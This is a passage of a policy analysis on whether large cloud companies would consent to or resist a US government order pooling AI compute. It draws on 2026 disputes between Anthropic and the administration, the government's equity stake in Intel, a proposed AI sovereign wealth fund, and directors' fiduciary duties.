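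Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the most explicit argument that the government would need willing companies. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms. He argues that nationalizing the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and that paying less would meet strong legal and political opposition. Unwilling partners could also delay the project with long lawsuits. And because investors value the big technology companies partly for their prospects in AI, an order that stopped the companies from profiting from AI could bring down the stock market. He concludes that the companies must be able to make money from the project.

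Belfield's partnership would become less voluntary over time. It would begin with a pilot project that buys the next generation of chips in advance. If the pilot went well, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. A company that stayed out could still legally train its own frontier model, but it would have to use older chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so the government would also have to redirect their orders at the factories to put the same pressure on them.

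*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats consent more briefly, listing it among the open research questions about a US national project. Companies might join for money, extra compute, better data, help with security, less bureaucracy or patriotism, or because the law required it. The paper does not rank these incentives. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, oppose the project and would prefer an international halt.

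Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes the project already exists and takes no position on whether it is likely or desirable. Only a footnote discusses how the government might create it, by using the Defense Production Act to claim so much compute that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. The government would not need the other labs' agreement, but the owners of the chips would still have to obey the order or challenge it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute whether this use of the Act would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

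Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important" in remarks quoted by Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But his remark is poor evidence about the companies that would have to hand over their chips to a national project, because OpenAI would be an obvious candidate to lead one.

### A simple condition for fighting

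A small model helps to show which of these differences matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented, though a few start from the rents and chip counts estimated earlier. A company should fight an order if

p(V − C) + D > L + S

Here p is the company's chance of winning, V is the value of keeping the assets, and C is the payment the government offers for them. D is the value of delay, L is the cost of the fight, including any retaliation, and S is the value of the concessions the company gets for consenting.

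A company that consents receives C + S. A company that fights keeps assets worth V if it wins. If it loses, it gives them up, and the model assumes it receives the same payment, C, as a company that consents, but none of the concessions, S. It gains D and pays L either way, so fighting is worth pV + (1 − p)C + D − L. Fighting is the better choice when this exceeds C + S, which simplifies to the condition above.

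Suppose a cloud provider about Amazon's size must hand over half its compute for one fixed year. Market rent on those chips is $17 billion, but keeping them is worth $22 billion, including the other business their users bring. The company has a 40% chance of winning in court, and the court suspends the order for four months while it decides. If the company loses, it has still kept the chips for a third of the year, so D is 0.6 × 1/3 × (V − C). If it is paid full market rent, D is $1 billion.

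The second company owns a leading lab and must give it up permanently, along with 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about what Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. The chips alone are worth roughly $100 billion, or four years' rent. The lab and chips together are worth $500 billion to the company. It also has a 40% chance of winning and values the delay at $10 billion.

| Case (billions of dollars) | V | C | D | L | S | p(V − C) + D | L + S | Better choice |
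|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud landlord, market rent | 22 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Consent |
| Cloud landlord, token payment | 22 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 4 | Fight |
| Lab owner, leading lab, full price for chips | 500 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 170 | 80 | Fight |
| Lab owner, lab far behind, token payment | 120 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 56 | 80 | Consent |

The landlord's choice depends mainly on the payment. With these numbers, it consents if the government pays at least about $15 billion, or 90% of market rent. If Congress appropriated the money, the government could buy the landlord's agreement fairly cheaply.

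Paying for the chips would not persuade the owner of a leading lab to agree, because the lab accounts for most of what the company would lose. It would agree only if the concessions were worth more than $140 billion. The government could offer it a large share of the merged project, or raise L by threatening its other businesses.

The last row shows the bargain in *AI 2027*. The company accepts a token payment because its lab has fallen so far behind that it has little to protect. With that payment and the same concessions, it would agree only if its lab and chips were worth less than $180 billion, about a third of their value in the row above. The scenario's trailing companies could plausibly be in that position by November 2027, but a company whose lab was still competing for first place would not be.

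The model treats each company as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the conflict between executives and shareholders. Consent makes sense for the landlord with a token payment only if the concessions are worth more than $9 billion to the company. A chief executive might personally value a seat on the Oversight Committee that highly, but the shareholders would get nothing from the seat and would want the company to go to court.

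## Two confrontations over Anthropic in 2026

The consolidation in *AI 2027* works because every company agrees to it. A president who could not get them all to agree might pressure one company and see whether the others defended it. The Trump administration put heavy pressure on Anthropic twice in 2026. Neither dispute was about chips, but in both, the four hyperscalers had to decide whether to help another company resist the government.

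### The Pentagon's demand

The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. The contract barred their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which would have removed both limits.

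Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept by February 27. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude without the contractual limits rather than a Claude retrained to drop its own objections, which would have been much harder to defend in court. Anthropic rejected the demand on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

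The administration then used its power as a customer instead of the Defense Production Act. On the afternoon of February 27, the president told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About 90 minutes later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing by four technology trade groups, describes both orders.

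Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement could have put Anthropic out of business. Anthropic's main compute suppliers, Amazon and Google, both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and they would have had to choose between the military and one of their largest customers. The government could have cut off a frontier lab's compute by threatening its suppliers' military business, without any legal power over compute.

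The formal decision Hegseth signed on March 3 was narrower. Amodei said one of the laws behind it would not affect Anthropic's business unrelated to Pentagon contracts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* described this as some reassurance to customers and investors.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that let the Pentagon shut out suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. No administration had publicly used such powers against an American company before. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

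| Date in 2026 | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Temporarily blocks the designation | |
| April 8 | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| August 27 | Rules for Anthropic on all but one claim | |
| September 25 | | Upholds the designation, 2 to 1 |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the administration had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit judges gave the Pentagon more deference on national security.

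They also disagreed with Anthropic about what a supply chain risk is. The law under review in Washington covers the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile actors, such as foreign spies. The majority held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," so a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product can qualify. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception.

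*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, one of the four trade groups, warns that the ruling could turn a security law into a way of coercing contractors. Officials could also label any hyperscaler that sells to the Pentagon a risk if it enforced contract terms they considered too restrictive. An administration that wanted a company's chips could therefore threaten it with that label, as well as the penalties in the Defense Production Act, if it resisted.

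The two rulings concern different laws, so Anthropic's victory in California does not cancel its defeat in Washington. The D.C. Circuit case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

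When a government can choose which legal power to use, it can sometimes also choose which court will hear a challenge. Only one of the two courts helped Anthropic quickly. The California judge acted 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit let the designation stand while it considered the case, and the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude from its systems passed on September 2, three weeks before the court ruled.

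The D.C. Circuit refused the suspension after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. Any company that sues alone faces the same comparison. A court would find it harder to call the harm contained if four companies sued together with evidence of harm to thousands of their customers.

### What the other companies did

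Microsoft went furthest. On March 10, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) filed its own brief asking the California judge to pause the designation for existing contracts. It had a direct interest because it had built Claude into products it sells to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given its contractors none, so Microsoft would have had to start reviewing and rebuilding those products immediately.

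Microsoft also warned in the brief that if officials could answer a contract dispute with a security designation, every contractor would have to plan for that risk, and some might stop working for the government. The company agreed with Anthropic that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control.

But Microsoft asked the judge to pause the designation, not strike it down. It said the most important reason for a pause was to give the two sides time to negotiate, and pointed out that OpenAI had just reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It also stressed that it wanted the military to have the best American technology, and that the government already agreed with it on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The brief suggests that Microsoft wanted to change the government's mind while keeping it as a customer.

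Four trade associations filed blunter briefs in both courts: TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Software & Information Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. They represent companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to Briefly's *Tech industry rallies behind Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, and Amazon is a longtime member of CCIA. In Washington they asked the court to set the designation aside, arguing that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures and probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In California they warned that government procurement would become "contingent on political favor rather than the rule of law," in a passage TechNet publicized.

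Two of Microsoft's lawyers also worked on the associations' Washington brief, so Microsoft and the associations probably did some coordination. Objecting through an association is safe because officials cannot easily punish hundreds of members at once, and no single company has to sign. But outsiders cannot tell how much any one member cares.

By late August, none of the four companies had filed in its own name at the D.C. Circuit, and no large technology company had told the court it agreed with Hegseth. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief there, but only in their personal capacities. On one day in April, the court received 15 briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including former judges and Catholic theologians, and one supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

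Rozenshtein writes that by the time Hegseth set his deadline, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to his terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed for classified work too. OpenAI published its agreement on March 2, three days after the president told agencies to drop Anthropic. In its brief, Microsoft presents that agreement as addressing the same concerns Anthropic had raised, so OpenAI may not have simply given in. But the Pentagon could ban Anthropic because it had other suppliers.

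The industry was more united in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft signed a joint brief supporting Apple. Each held customers' private data and could expect a similar demand, and none of them stood to win a contract if Apple lost. In 2026, some of the companies best placed to defend Anthropic were also competing to replace it.

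### The suspension of Fable 5

The June dispute began with Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April Anthropic gave the first one to 12 partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse. Amazon's researchers soon found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic.

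*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on conversations with two people familiar with Amazon. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also said that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

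On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it a 90-minute deadline. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a directive under export control law. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

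Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the directive, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Amazon's calls are less certain than the directive because the accounts of them rely on anonymous sources. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. Amazon's research report does exist. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, an outside security executive, who thought the government had overreacted.

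Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later told a member of Congress that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global reported, but would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Officials had other reasons to act, so Amazon's warning may have affected when they acted more than whether they did. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had also approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

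Anthropic complied but disagreed, saying that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It sent technical staff to Washington within two days. Talks stalled, but by June 18 the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that included a shared method for judging such weaknesses. The government partly lifted the restrictions after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

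Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, had called the directive's legal basis "very shaky." Negotiating still made sense for Anthropic because it had filed to go public, and every day without its best models helped its competitors. The Pentagon case took more than six months to reach a ruling in Washington. When an order takes effect within hours, a company with a good legal case may still lose more by waiting for a court than by making a deal.

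### Cloud companies as the government's partners

Amazon's behavior is surprising because the suspension hurt Anthropic, one of its best customers and most valuable investments. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in the company and rents it a large amount of compute. Commercial rivalry is a weak explanation, since Amazon's own models trail the leaders and it was in a poor position to win Fable's users.

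A better explanation is that Amazon was protecting its position as a trusted supplier. It runs computing for governments, banks and many other businesses that AI-assisted hacking could harm. If Amazon had kept quiet and an attack had followed, those customers and the White House would have asked why. Jassy may also have been sincerely worried, and he may not have expected the government to react so strongly. Whatever his motive, he put Amazon's relationship with the government, or its customers' safety, ahead of protecting Anthropic from the government.

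Amazon then stayed out of the talks between Anthropic and the administration. Google, Anthropic's other main supplier, was less publicly involved. OpenAI's Sam Altman said nothing publicly about the dispute, at least in its first week. The most visible support came from outside the large companies. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes a letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

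The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud companies could become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Labs depend on these companies to train and run models, and the companies have the staff to test what those models can do. The government can learn things from a cloud company that a lab might prefer to explain later or in its own way.

Cloud companies would be just as useful to officials planning a compute pooling mandate. They know which clusters are running, which customers could move, and how long it would take to prepare the chips for another lab. A hyperscaler could offer this knowledge early in return for a say in how the order worked, perhaps steering it toward older chips or a competitor's data centers. This would draw much less attention than a lawsuit, and the public might not hear about it until the order came out.

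A cloud supplier with a reputation for reporting its tenants may find it harder to sign new ones, though, because labs choose their suppliers. Some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. But only a few companies can rent out compute on this scale, so a lab that left Amazon would probably move to another supplier with close ties to Washington.

### Solidarity or self-protection

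The Pentagon dispute can be seen as a show of unity. All the main trade associations opposed the designation, Microsoft publicly criticized one of its largest customers, and no company supported Hegseth in the D.C. Circuit. Companies had good reason to worry about the precedent, since the power he used against Anthropic could be used against any contractor.

Self-interest explains the four companies' behavior better than solidarity does, although Microsoft's case shows that both motives can lead to the same action. Microsoft, the only one to file its own brief, had products at stake, and it filed in the trial court, where it could hope for immediate relief. The others let their associations speak for them. If the precedent had been the main concern, the four should have behaved more alike, because it threatened all of them. They should also have cared most about the D.C. Circuit, whose ruling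 would bind future cases under the law in question.

The Fable dispute supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it first appears. A company can report a security problem to officials without asking them to punish a rival, and nobody has established what the five other companies said. The dispute does show that a company with billions invested in a lab will not necessarily protect it. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

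Both disputes involved the same administration and the same target, so they are a poor guide to how the companies would treat each other. Senior figures around the president already disliked Anthropic, which made defending it unusually risky politically. Anthropic also competes with Google, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon might have more sympathy for another cloud company facing an order they could expect to receive next.

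The companies' unity would probably depend on how many of them the order covered. If it took half of Amazon's chips and left the other three companies alone, they would likely support Amazon through their trade associations while trying to win its customers. If it covered all four, each would be fighting to protect its own property. Even then, the choice of lab could divide them, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic.

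The government could also try to prevent a united front by offering better terms to the first company to sign. The Pentagon had a similar advantage in February, when its existing agreements with other labs made Anthropic's refusal look like an exception. An administration that wanted to pool compute would therefore have reason to settle privately with one hyperscaler before announcing anything to the rest.

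### How a demand for chips would differ

Money could settle a dispute over chips more easily than it could have settled the one over Claude. Anthropic was defending two limits that it considered matters of principle, so a larger contract would not have helped. A hyperscaler would object mostly to the price, unless it needed the chips for its own leading lab.

A company challenging an order to allocate its compute would also lack some of the arguments that helped Anthropic. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, and the trade associations argued that the government was forcing Anthropic to change an expressive product. Renting out processors involves very little expression. A hyperscaler could still claim retaliation if officials took its chips because its chief executive had criticized them, but it would have to rely on the limits of the statute and on its property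 rights to fight an ordinary allocation order.

On the other hand, chips are harder to replace than a model. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, several other labs could supply a similar model. The government could also get 50,000 chips elsewhere if one company refused, but replacing millions would mean taking chips that the other companies were already renting to customers. The larger the national project, the harder it would be for the government to do without any one of the four companies.

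Threatening a ban would be awkward for the same reason. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk while threatening to use a law meant for products the country cannot do without. The contradiction would be worse with chips, because officials could hardly declare Amazon's data centers too dangerous for the military and then run the nation's most important AI project in them. They could threaten other parts of Amazon's government business, but only where the government could manage without Amazon.

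The Fable directive is also a misleading guide to how quickly the government could get results. It only required Anthropic to stop doing something, which the company could do in an evening by switching off two models. An order to hand over a cluster would require the owner to move its customers, admit another lab's engineers and keep the machines running for months. The owner could do all of this slowly and still comply with the letter of the order. The government could more easily get results from an order limiting the size of the owner's training runs, because that too would only require the owner to stop doing something.

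## Government equity stakes and what directors owe shareholders

In August 2025 the US government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without ordering the company to do anything. Intel's directors voted to issue the shares after two weeks of pressure. A hyperscaler's board could face a similar choice over compute and, like Intel's, would worry that its shareholders might sue.

### The pressure on Intel

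The government's leverage over Intel was money it had promised but not yet paid. Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories, the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.8 billion for plants in four states and up to $3 billion for a secure production line for defense chips. Intel shareholder Richard Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) quotes Intel's finance chief calling the main grant agreement "ironclad" in December 2024. Intel had received only about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration paused the rest to renegotiate it, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

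On August 7 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump later said he had asked for 10% of the company at that meeting and that Tan had said he would consider it. About a week after the meeting, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, presented the government's offer to release $8.9 billion in grants in return for the stock.

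Intel's notes of a follow-up call have since come out in court, and Stan (2026) relays WIRED's account of them in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested the directors consider the value of having the administration on their side, including with customers. The directors recorded in their minutes that they did not find the economic terms attractive. Two days later, on August 22, they approved the deal.

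### The terms and the price

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, states that the company agreed to issue the government 433 million shares, or 9.9% of its stock. Intel put 159 million of them in escrow, to be released as the money for the secure production line arrives. If that program ends before Intel has received all the money, the government still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing. The government can buy another 241 million shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business within five years.

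In return, the government gave Intel the grants and released it from most of its obligations under the main grant agreement. The government also promised to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters, including any proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

Intel's shareholders did not vote on the deal. Nasdaq, which lists Intel and all four hyperscalers, generally requires a vote when a company issues 20% or more of its stock below the market price. The shares and warrants in the Intel deal together came to about 15%. A government that wanted a similar stake in Amazon or Microsoft would therefore need to persuade only the board.

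Intel (2025) announced the deal as an $8.9 billion government investment. Three days later, Trump wrote that he had paid zero for stock worth about $11 billion. Which description is more accurate depends on whether Intel would have received the grants anyway. If its chance of receiving them without a deal was q, signing cost the other shareholders 11 − 8.9(1 − q) billion dollars. The cost was $11 billion if Intel was certain to receive the grants, about $6.6 billion if the chance was 50%, and $2.1 billion if the grants were already lost.

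The formula leaves out the warrants, the release from the grant conditions and, probably most important, the value of ending the president's attacks on the company. Directors could reasonably have valued an end to the attacks highly, because Intel sells to businesses that also want to stay on good terms with the White House.

Intel's shares have more than doubled since, and in late November the government's stake was worth close to $25 billion. That makes the deal look good for taxpayers, but it is weak evidence that the directors chose well. The shares might have risen anyway, in which case Intel's other shareholders gave up $25 billion of stock for $8.9 billion in grants.

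Intel warned investors about several risks of its deal with the government that would also apply to a hyperscaler. Congress, a court or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorized, and the Commerce Department can amend it unilaterally to comply with new federal laws. Other agencies might want shares in exchange for their grants. Intel also made 76% of its 2024 sales outside the United States, where governments might treat it differently once Washington was a major shareholder. This would probably be harder for a cloud company than for a chipmaker, because foreign governments and businesses store their data with cloud companies.

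### The shareholder suit

Paisner sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in Delaware on March 5, 2026. He asks the court to cancel the government's shares and make the directors pay damages. The case moved to federal court in April, and in May both sets of defendants asked the judge to dismiss it, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The judge is due to hear it on December 10, so there is no outcome yet.

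Among other claims, Paisner argues that the deal was illegal whatever Intel got for it. The CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees, and he says neither it nor any other law lets the government acquire stock in a public company this way. The Justice Department says the act expressly allows the arrangement. The dispute matters well beyond Intel because the administration has made about 30 such deals, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article that describes their legal basis as weak.

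His other main claim is that the directors never properly examined whether the deal was legal or what alternatives they had. He adds that their law firm had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work, and that the voting agreement helped the directors keep their seats. Intel's lawyers answer that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

Paisner also argues that the directors could not judge the offer independently because, after seeing what Trump did to Tan, each feared a public attack on his or her own reputation. If the judge accepts this argument, a president could make almost any settlement with a large company legally vulnerable just by threatening its executives. Rejecting it would give directors more freedom to give in to such threats. Fear alone is probably not enough to show that directors lacked independence, since boards often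 make decisions under some kind of threat.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

The Intel deal gave the government shares in a struggling company that needed government money. By early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that the public own half of the leading AI companies, which were doing well. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman approached Sanders privately soon after he announced the plan, and that the two met.

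On June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The article described Anthropic as not taking part. The administration was reportedly already talking to OpenAI, but the details were not final (Chen, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, 2026). Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against government stakes.

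In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). As of July, the administration had not published details of its talks with the industry, according to a congressional research report described by IANS (2026).

No public account shows that officials asked Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta for a stake, and none of the four is known to have responded to the idea. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's AWS, did make supportive statements when Intel, which supplies both companies with chips, announced the government's stake in it. They risked little by praising a supplier's deal, but giving the government a 5% stake in a hyperscaler would cost its shareholders $50 billion for every trillion dollars the company is worth,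 and its directors would have to explain what the company got in return.

A government stake in only some of the labs could also affect who leads a national project. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem of a government regulating a company it partly owns. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Google, it would profit from choosing OpenAI to receive the other companies' chips.

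### What the Sanders bill would do to the four companies

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, that would give the Treasury 50% of every company earning more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill counts AI data centers and computing infrastructure as AI businesses, so it would cover cloud companies as well as labs. Companies with large non-AI businesses would first have to separate their AI business, and the Treasury would take half of that.

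The founders would lose control of the AI businesses because the Treasury would receive a proportional share of each class of stock, including the shares with extra votes. If Meta spun off its AI business with its existing share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's votes in the new company would fall from about 61% to about 30%, and the Treasury would hold 50%. The Treasury could then block any merger that needed a majority of all votes, and would need only one additional vote to approve such a merger.

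But the bill would be a poor tool for pooling compute. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares, and the bill would bar it from using them to coordinate competing companies. Combining two labs, or making one company give its chips to another, would seem to count as such coordination. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this limit when the government's directors at every company would have the same goals.

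The bill would also let the government's representatives on each board pursue worker welfare, public safety and other listed goals even when this hurt the company financially, and nobody could sue them for it. Congress would have to pass a law like this if it wanted directors to put national goals ahead of shareholders. Without one, a director the government placed on Amazon's board would owe Amazon the same duties as any other director.

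Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill went no further than committee. If it did pass, the companies or their shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

### Does fiduciary duty oblige a company to resist?

The hyperscalers' directors must act for their company and its shareholders, but they have a lot of freedom in deciding how. That freedom weakens an argument sometimes made by people who expect the companies to fight a pooling order, which is that directors would have no choice because giving up valuable assets would violate their fiduciary duty.

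Directors have two main duties. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). If they have done both and acted in good faith, courts usually accept their decision under the business judgment rule, even if it turns out badly. Most large companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder who wants money from them normally has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

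Directors may not knowingly break a valid law, even if doing so would be profitable. The Delaware Court of Chancery said so in 2011 in a case about Massey Energy, a coal company accused of treating safety violations as a cost of business. A hyperscaler's board therefore could not defy a lawful allocation order, even though the fine is only $10,000. If the order's legality were doubtful, the board could challenge it, with or without obeying it in the meantime, or decide that a lawsuit was not worth the trouble.

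In choosing between these options, a board may consider every factor in the fight-or-consent condition except concessions that benefit only the executives. A chief executive who traded the company's chips for a personal seat on a powerful committee, as the executives in *AI 2027* arguably do, would face much greater legal risk than one who traded them for a tax break for the company.

Courts also consider how directors reached their decision. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting with no written analysis of the price. Intel's board met three times in nine days with lawyers present, which should help the board's defense, though Paisner says those meetings were for show. A hyperscaler's directors would struggle to build a comparable record if officials gave them 90 minutes, as they gave Anthropic in June.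 Courts allow for emergencies, but a board that expects such a demand would do well to get legal advice and estimates of its chips' value beforehand.

Fiduciary duty could still require directors to resist if the government offered almost nothing. Shareholders can sue over waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would think the company got adequate value. They rarely win, but a token payment for half of a company's compute might be an exception, unless the directors could show that refusing would have cost the company even more.

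Shareholders can also sue when a board decides to obey a law it believes is invalid. In the 1930s, Carter Coal's directors considered a federal coal code unconstitutional but accepted it because the tax for refusing was too high. James Carter, a shareholder, sued the company and the government, and in 1936 the Supreme Court struck the law down. Even if a hyperscaler's board consented to a handover, its shareholders might therefore sue to stop it, although modern courts give boards a good deal of control over suits brought in the company's name.

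### Who controls the votes

Unlike Intel's directors, Zuckerberg does not have to worry that investors could replace him at Meta. The voting figures below are approximate and date from early 2025.

| Company | State of incorporation in 2025 | Founders' voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Delaware | Zuckerberg, 61% |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52% together |
| Amazon | Delaware | Jeff Bezos, under 10% |
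| Microsoft | Washington | Bill Gates, about 1% |

Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares, in which the founders' shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. Zuckerberg can elect or remove Meta's whole board by himself. Page and Brin together can do the same at Alphabet, but neither has a majority alone. At Microsoft and Amazon, each share has one vote, and most of the votes belong to large investment funds and other outside shareholders.

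If Zuckerberg decided to join a national project, other shareholders could sell their shares or sue, but they could not vote him out. Nadella or Andy Jassy would first have to convince a board he does not control. The directors would then have to defend the decision at the next annual election, where an activist investor might campaign to replace them. Founder control could also prolong a fight with the government, since Zuckerberg could refuse to settle long after other shareholders wanted to.

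Zuckerberg's control of Meta also gives the government a single person to pressure or persuade. Trump's attack on Tan worked partly because Tan wanted to keep his job. Officials could not threaten Zuckerberg's job in the same way, but they might offer him influence over the national project, which he seems more likely than most chief executives to value.

Any personal benefit of that kind would weaken Zuckerberg's legal position. When a controlling shareholder gets something the others do not, Delaware courts may examine whether the deal was fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders approved it. A 2025 change in Delaware law made that approval easier to rely on. Shareholders have stopped Zuckerberg before. In 2017, after shareholders sued, Facebook (now Meta) dropped a plan for non-voting stock that would have preserved his control. It later paid almost $70 million toward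 their lawyers' fees.

In early 2025, Meta reportedly considered moving its legal incorporation out of Delaware. Texas, one of the states trying to attract companies that leave Delaware, has made it harder for small shareholders to sue directors. A move there would make it harder for those shareholders to challenge a founder's decision to join a national project.

### When shareholders would get a vote

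The founders' votes would matter mostly through their control of the board, because shareholders probably would not vote on a pooling deal. Delaware requires a majority of all outstanding votes for a company to merge, or to sell or lease "all or substantially all" of its assets. Washington, where Microsoft is incorporated, requires two-thirds by default, though a company's articles can lower this to a majority.

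Courts decide whether shareholders must vote on a sale of assets by looking at how large the assets are and how much the business depends on them. In 1974 a Delaware court let Signal Companies sell its oil business, about 26% of its assets, without a vote. In 1981 another required a vote on a sale of about 51% of a company's assets. Half of Alphabet's AI compute, valued at four years' rent, would be worth around $150 billion, a small part of a company worth trillions. An allocation order that lasted a year would be even less likely to require a vote.

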